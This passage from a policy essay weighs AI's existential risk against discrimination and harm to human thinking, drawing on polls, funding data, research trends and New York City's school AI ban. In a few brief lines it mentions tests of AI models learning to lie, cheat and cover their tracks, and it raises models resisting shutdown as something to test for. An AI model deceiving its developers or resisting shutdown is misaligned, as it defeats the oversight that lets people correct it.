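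The American public is more pessimistic about AI's effect on creativity than Elon's experts. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Fifty-three percent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 percent expected it to make them better. On solving problems, 38 percent expected people to get worse and 29 percent expected them to get better.

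Pew also asked a question that comes closer to a ranking. It asked the 57 percent of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common kind of answer, given by about a quarter of them, or roughly one adult in seven, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. This is the best support for the capacity-first view in any of these polls, because nobody suggested the answer to them. But the category includes loneliness and lost friendships as well as lost skills, and people would not necessarily act first on the reason they thought of first.

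These answers show that worry about human abilities extends beyond professors and think tanks. They cannot show whether people's thinking is getting worse, because most respondents have no way of observing that and some may be repeating what they have read.

### Worry and priority

Polls from autumn 2026 show that Americans are worried about AI in general. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September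 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The Quinnipiac figure is higher than Pew's 53 percent for creativity, but this doesn't show that Americans put survival first. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that might happen, while Pew asked what they expected to happen. A person can be somewhat concerned about a house fire without expecting one. The polls were also more than a year apart, and the warnings from AI company employees came out in the same month as Quinnipiac's poll.

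People want AI to slow down for different reasons, so that wish doesn't show how they rank the harms either. A teacher who wants more time to redesign her lessons and an engineer who wants more time to solve alignment would both tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. Someone who fears discrimination might say the same, although releasing new models more slowly would not help a person whom an old hiring program has already rejected.

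Even a poll that asked identical questions about every harm could miss the order in which people would deal with them. Suppose 90 people out of 100 say they are worried about weaker thinking and 60 say they are worried about extinction. If 55 of those 60 would still spend the next dollar on preventing extinction, a majority would put extinction first, even though fewer people worry about it. The poll could miss this because people can report as much worry as they like about every harm, without making the trade-offs that setting priorities requires.

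Few polls ask people which AI risks should be addressed first. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in survey experiments that people were more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential risk, but this too compares how worried people are, not what they would prioritize. A better poll would ask people to divide $100 among programs such as independent tests of dangerous models, inspections of hiring software, and lessons in reasoning without AI. It would first tell half of them what experts think each program could achieve. If both halves divided the money similarly, the choice would depend more on people's values than on their beliefs about the facts.

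Such a poll could also ask people how many deaths they would consider as bad as the permanent loss of democratic government. The severity scale has a single answer to that question built in for everyone. AI experts know more than other people about whether a model can deceive its developers or whether an AI tutor harms learning, but they have no special authority on how much self-government is worth. A representative sample of citizens would be a better panel for that question than 272 specialists.

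## Whether attention to one harm takes it from another

Ranking AI's harms matters most when work on one leaves less time or attention for the others. Legislators who have time for only one technology bill a year must choose between a law on runaway AI and a law on biased hiring software. They hardly need to choose if passing the first makes the second more likely.

### The distraction claim

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and neglect the harms AI already causes. They list biased algorithms, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They trace many of the warnings about existential risk to company leaders, who have a financial interest in how societies govern AI, and to longtermists. One leading longtermist,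 the philosopher William MacAskill, concedes that longtermism favors moving resources away from present problems such as global poverty.

Jecker and colleagues neither ask people to ignore existential risk nor measure how much attention it diverts. They cite a 2023 poll by the journal Nature, in which 58 percent of 1,600 scientists said that AI tools could entrench bias in research. The result shows concern about present harms, but it also suggests that that year's extinction warnings had not displaced that concern. Their list of harms omits weakened thinking, though 69 percent of the scientists had a similar worry, that AI would lead researchers to rely on patterns they did not understand.

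*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, suggested in 2023 that a whole society can fix on one danger because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it. This is plausible, but the attention could be taken from any subject, not only from other AI harms. A newspaper that runs a story about rogue AI might drop one about biased lending, or one about football.

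Some prominent people openly rank the harms. *Whose Safety?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 called superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". These remarks are dismissive, but someone who makes them can still support a law against discrimination in lending.

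### How extinction headlines affect readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat, another's about its present harms and the third's about its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

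Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
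| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the figures for those harms would be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only one of those is significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third and largest study found no such fall, and its results rule out one of more than about 0.2 points at the 95 percent confidence level.

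Hoes and Gilardi report that participants were more concerned about present harms than existential ones when rating capability and likelihood, but rated the impact of both about equally.

The article names bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical problems as the leading present concerns. It does not mention weaker thinking or report a separate result for it, so it offers only indirect reassurance to people who hold the capacity-first view. People who can worry about both extinction and bias can probably worry about weaker thinking too.

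Institutions have less freedom than readers, since the time a committee gives to rogue AI is not available for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

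### Politics, searches and research papers

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) look at what institutions did. They divide the distraction claim into four supposed effects of extinction talk: investment in AI grows, executives dominate policy debates, companies talk mainly about the future, and politicians legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

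They find the claim largely unsupported. They argue that ChatGPT's success better explains the investment, and that executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing down risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the laws the paper cites.

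Those examples are out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that September Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But these events do not show that one concern displaced the other, since the federal government retreated from enforcing discrimination law because it opposed the disparate-impact theory, not because it feared extinction from AI.

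Google searches from 2023 also give little sign that attention to extinction displaced attention to other harms. After extinction warnings spread that spring, searches for "AI ethics" rose by about one standard deviation and searches for "algorithmic bias" by half a standard deviation, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by half. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that fights biased software. Most other associations were too weak to distinguish from zero. Well-known critics of biased AI gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings.

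This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT was making people curious about almost everything to do with AI. Searches for bias might have risen further without the extinction warnings. Arvind Narayanan, who now argues that AI is a normal technology, once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

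*Whose Safety?* covers a longer period at ten leading conferences on AI and its ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share grew only from 4.6 to 6.0 percent because the conferences almost tripled in size. Together the two fields went from about 5 to 12 percent of all papers, so most of the share that safety gained came from other topics in AI research.

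Ethics papers became less common relative to safety papers, especially outside the three conferences devoted to ethics. At the other seven, ethics accounted for 4.2 percent of papers in 2025, compared with 6.4 percent for safety. Papers on cognitive and mental health threats were much rarer. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10, about 0.06 percent of the 2025 papers they searched.

The distraction claim has better support in the companies' published safety frameworks, which specify the dangers that would require a company to add safeguards. *Whose Safety?* reports that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no threshold for discrimination. If a model systematically disadvantaged Black users, nothing in such a framework would require the company to act. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Under NVIDIA's framework, cases of "unlawful discrimination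 at scale" go to an independent ethics committee. But developers also test for bias outside these documents, so the omission of discrimination is stronger evidence of lower formal priority than of neglect.

### Funding and neglectedness

Money is easier to compare than attention. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The funders listed in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, gave about $540 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. One funder, Coefficient Giving, would provide more than half of the 2026 total.

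Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. They also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and policy work as well as misalignment. Where clear figures exist, spending on alignment research alone is much smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports £27 million in total support for such research through an international program. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to a single AI safety nonprofit.

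Grants to groups working on fairness look small by comparison. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and Timnit Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two. Larger sums followed that November, when ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. In October 2025 a coalition called Humanity AI promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, jobs, culture and security. These concerns include much of the discrimination-first and capacity-first agendas.

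Research on AI and thinking seems to have no comparable list of funders. The OpenAI Foundation expected to give $250 million in 2026, and AI's impact on young people is one of its four concerns in this area, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. Even a quarter of that money would be a large sum for research in which a trial with 1,000 students counts as big. But OpenAI's foundation would then be a leading funder of research into whether products like OpenAI's harm young people.

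The growth in safety funding does not show that fairness groups lost money. Coefficient Giving donated around $1 billion to about a dozen causes in 2025, including some $400 million to AI safety. Some of that $400 million might otherwise have gone to global health, so the people who lose out may be poor families who need malaria nets. Jecker and colleagues raise that concern too, but it belongs to a separate dispute about AI versus other causes.

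The figures matter more for neglectedness, or how little funding a problem already receives. The worked example assumed that the world spent $1 billion on each harm. Suppose instead that it spends $1.8 billion on preventing the disaster and $50 million (an invented figure) on preventing damage to people's thinking. If doubling the larger budget removed 1 percent of the disaster risk, each extra dollar would save about two days of healthy life. Doubling the smaller budget would save as much per dollar if it repaired 0.05 percent of the damage to people's thinking, instead of the 5 percent assumed before. If doubling the larger budget removed 10 percent of the disaster risk, doubling the smaller one would have to repair about 0.5 percent of the damage to match it.

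On these assumptions, the next dollar should probably go to work on AI's harms to thinking. The case would fail if there weren't enough good projects to fund, which could also be true of alignment. A field with a few thousand workers can't triple its useful research in a year just because its funding has tripled. The argument also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own models.

### Classroom restrictions

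Efforts to protect people's ability to think receive less funding than efforts to prevent misalignment, but they have already led to one of the strictest rules on using AI. On 2 September 2026, New York City barred children up to eighth grade from using generative AI in school for a year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of those in the city's public schools.

The New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) sets out different rules for older students. Every high school student takes two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Up to 50,000 of them can join supervised pilots, including one of a mathematics tool used for up to 20 minutes a week. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, but no student of any age may use a companion chatbot in school.

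The city's reasons partly match the capacity-first view. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that generative AI can make it easier for students "to bypass thinking they need to do themselves". State senator Robert Jackson connected this to self-government, saying that a democracy educates children to "question, discern, imagine, and ultimately think for themselves". Mayor Zohran Mamdani also objected to companies profiting from children's data, a reason for restrictions that doesn't depend on whether chatbots harm children's thinking.

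Other governments have acted. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, reports that Los Angeles halted AI use on school devices for all students on the same day. Utah, a strongly Republican state, had already barred schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about students' learning. Seven states passed laws in 2026 on school devices and digital tools.

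More than three years of extinction warnings did not prevent any of this. Each harm has a different kind of law. Discrimination law covers employers and lenders nationwide, but enforcement is patchy. California's law on catastrophic risk requires developers to disclose information but doesn't stop them from building more capable models. New York City's rule bans a common use of AI, but only for children and only for one year.

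The ban may also miss much of the problem. In the Chinese county, the damage seemed to come largely from using AI for homework, and a pupil in New York can still open a chatbot at home. The city has promised recommendations by April 2027, but it will struggle to measure the ban's effect because it applied it to all the lower grades at once. If it had started with a random half of its schools, it could have compared their pupils with the rest.

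### Messages that move people to act

Campaigners need to know which harm to talk about, even if people can worry about several. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) reports tests of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

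Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to do that. They take the danger of extinction seriously and hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce it. The result supports this strategy, though it goes against the message they might have preferred.

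The method measures which messages people prefer to others, not how much any message raises concern. People who choose a message about jobs may still care about extinction, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than phoning a senator. Wording also affected the results, as one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the results for the whole mental health theme. The tests took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, and those warnings may have made extinction feel less abstract.

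None of the six themes was about losing the ability to think. Concern about children came closest, but focus groups connected it with teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Researchers could cheaply repeat the test with three added messages about reasoning.

### Remedies that help each other and remedies that compete

Some measures reduce several harms at once. An outside auditor with access to a model can test whether it deceives its developers and whether it marks down Black applicants. Swoboda and colleagues argue that the possibility of catastrophe strengthens the case for overseeing AI now, and that rules for present harms may reduce the later danger. Supporters of New York's ban combined concerns about children's thinking with concerns about misalignment. Jo Anne Simon, a state assembly member, backed it because tests had shown AI models learning to lie, cheat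 and cover their tracks.

People who write about AI do not always divide into camps. *From Paperclips to Bombs* studied LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss existential risk. It found that discussion shifted towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT's release, and that most writers dealt with the whole range of risks.

But a shared political cause does not guarantee compatible remedies. A company that cares most about biased output might have its engineers clean the data a model learns from. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this could do little about existential risk. If the same engineers could have tested whether the model resists being switched off, the company has had to choose between the two tasks.

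A remedy for one harm can also cause another. *Whose Safety?* cites studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to align models, harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. If a filter learns to treat a dialect as offensive, making the filter stricter will silence more of the dialect's speakers. Developers can reduce this risk by testing filters on different dialects.

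Restricting AI in schools to protect students' thinking may conflict with treating them equally. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that children from better-off families will learn to use AI at home while poor children in New York fall behind. He could be right about skill with AI, but the better-off children may also hand more of their homework to it. New York allows exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English, but being poor does not qualify a child for one.
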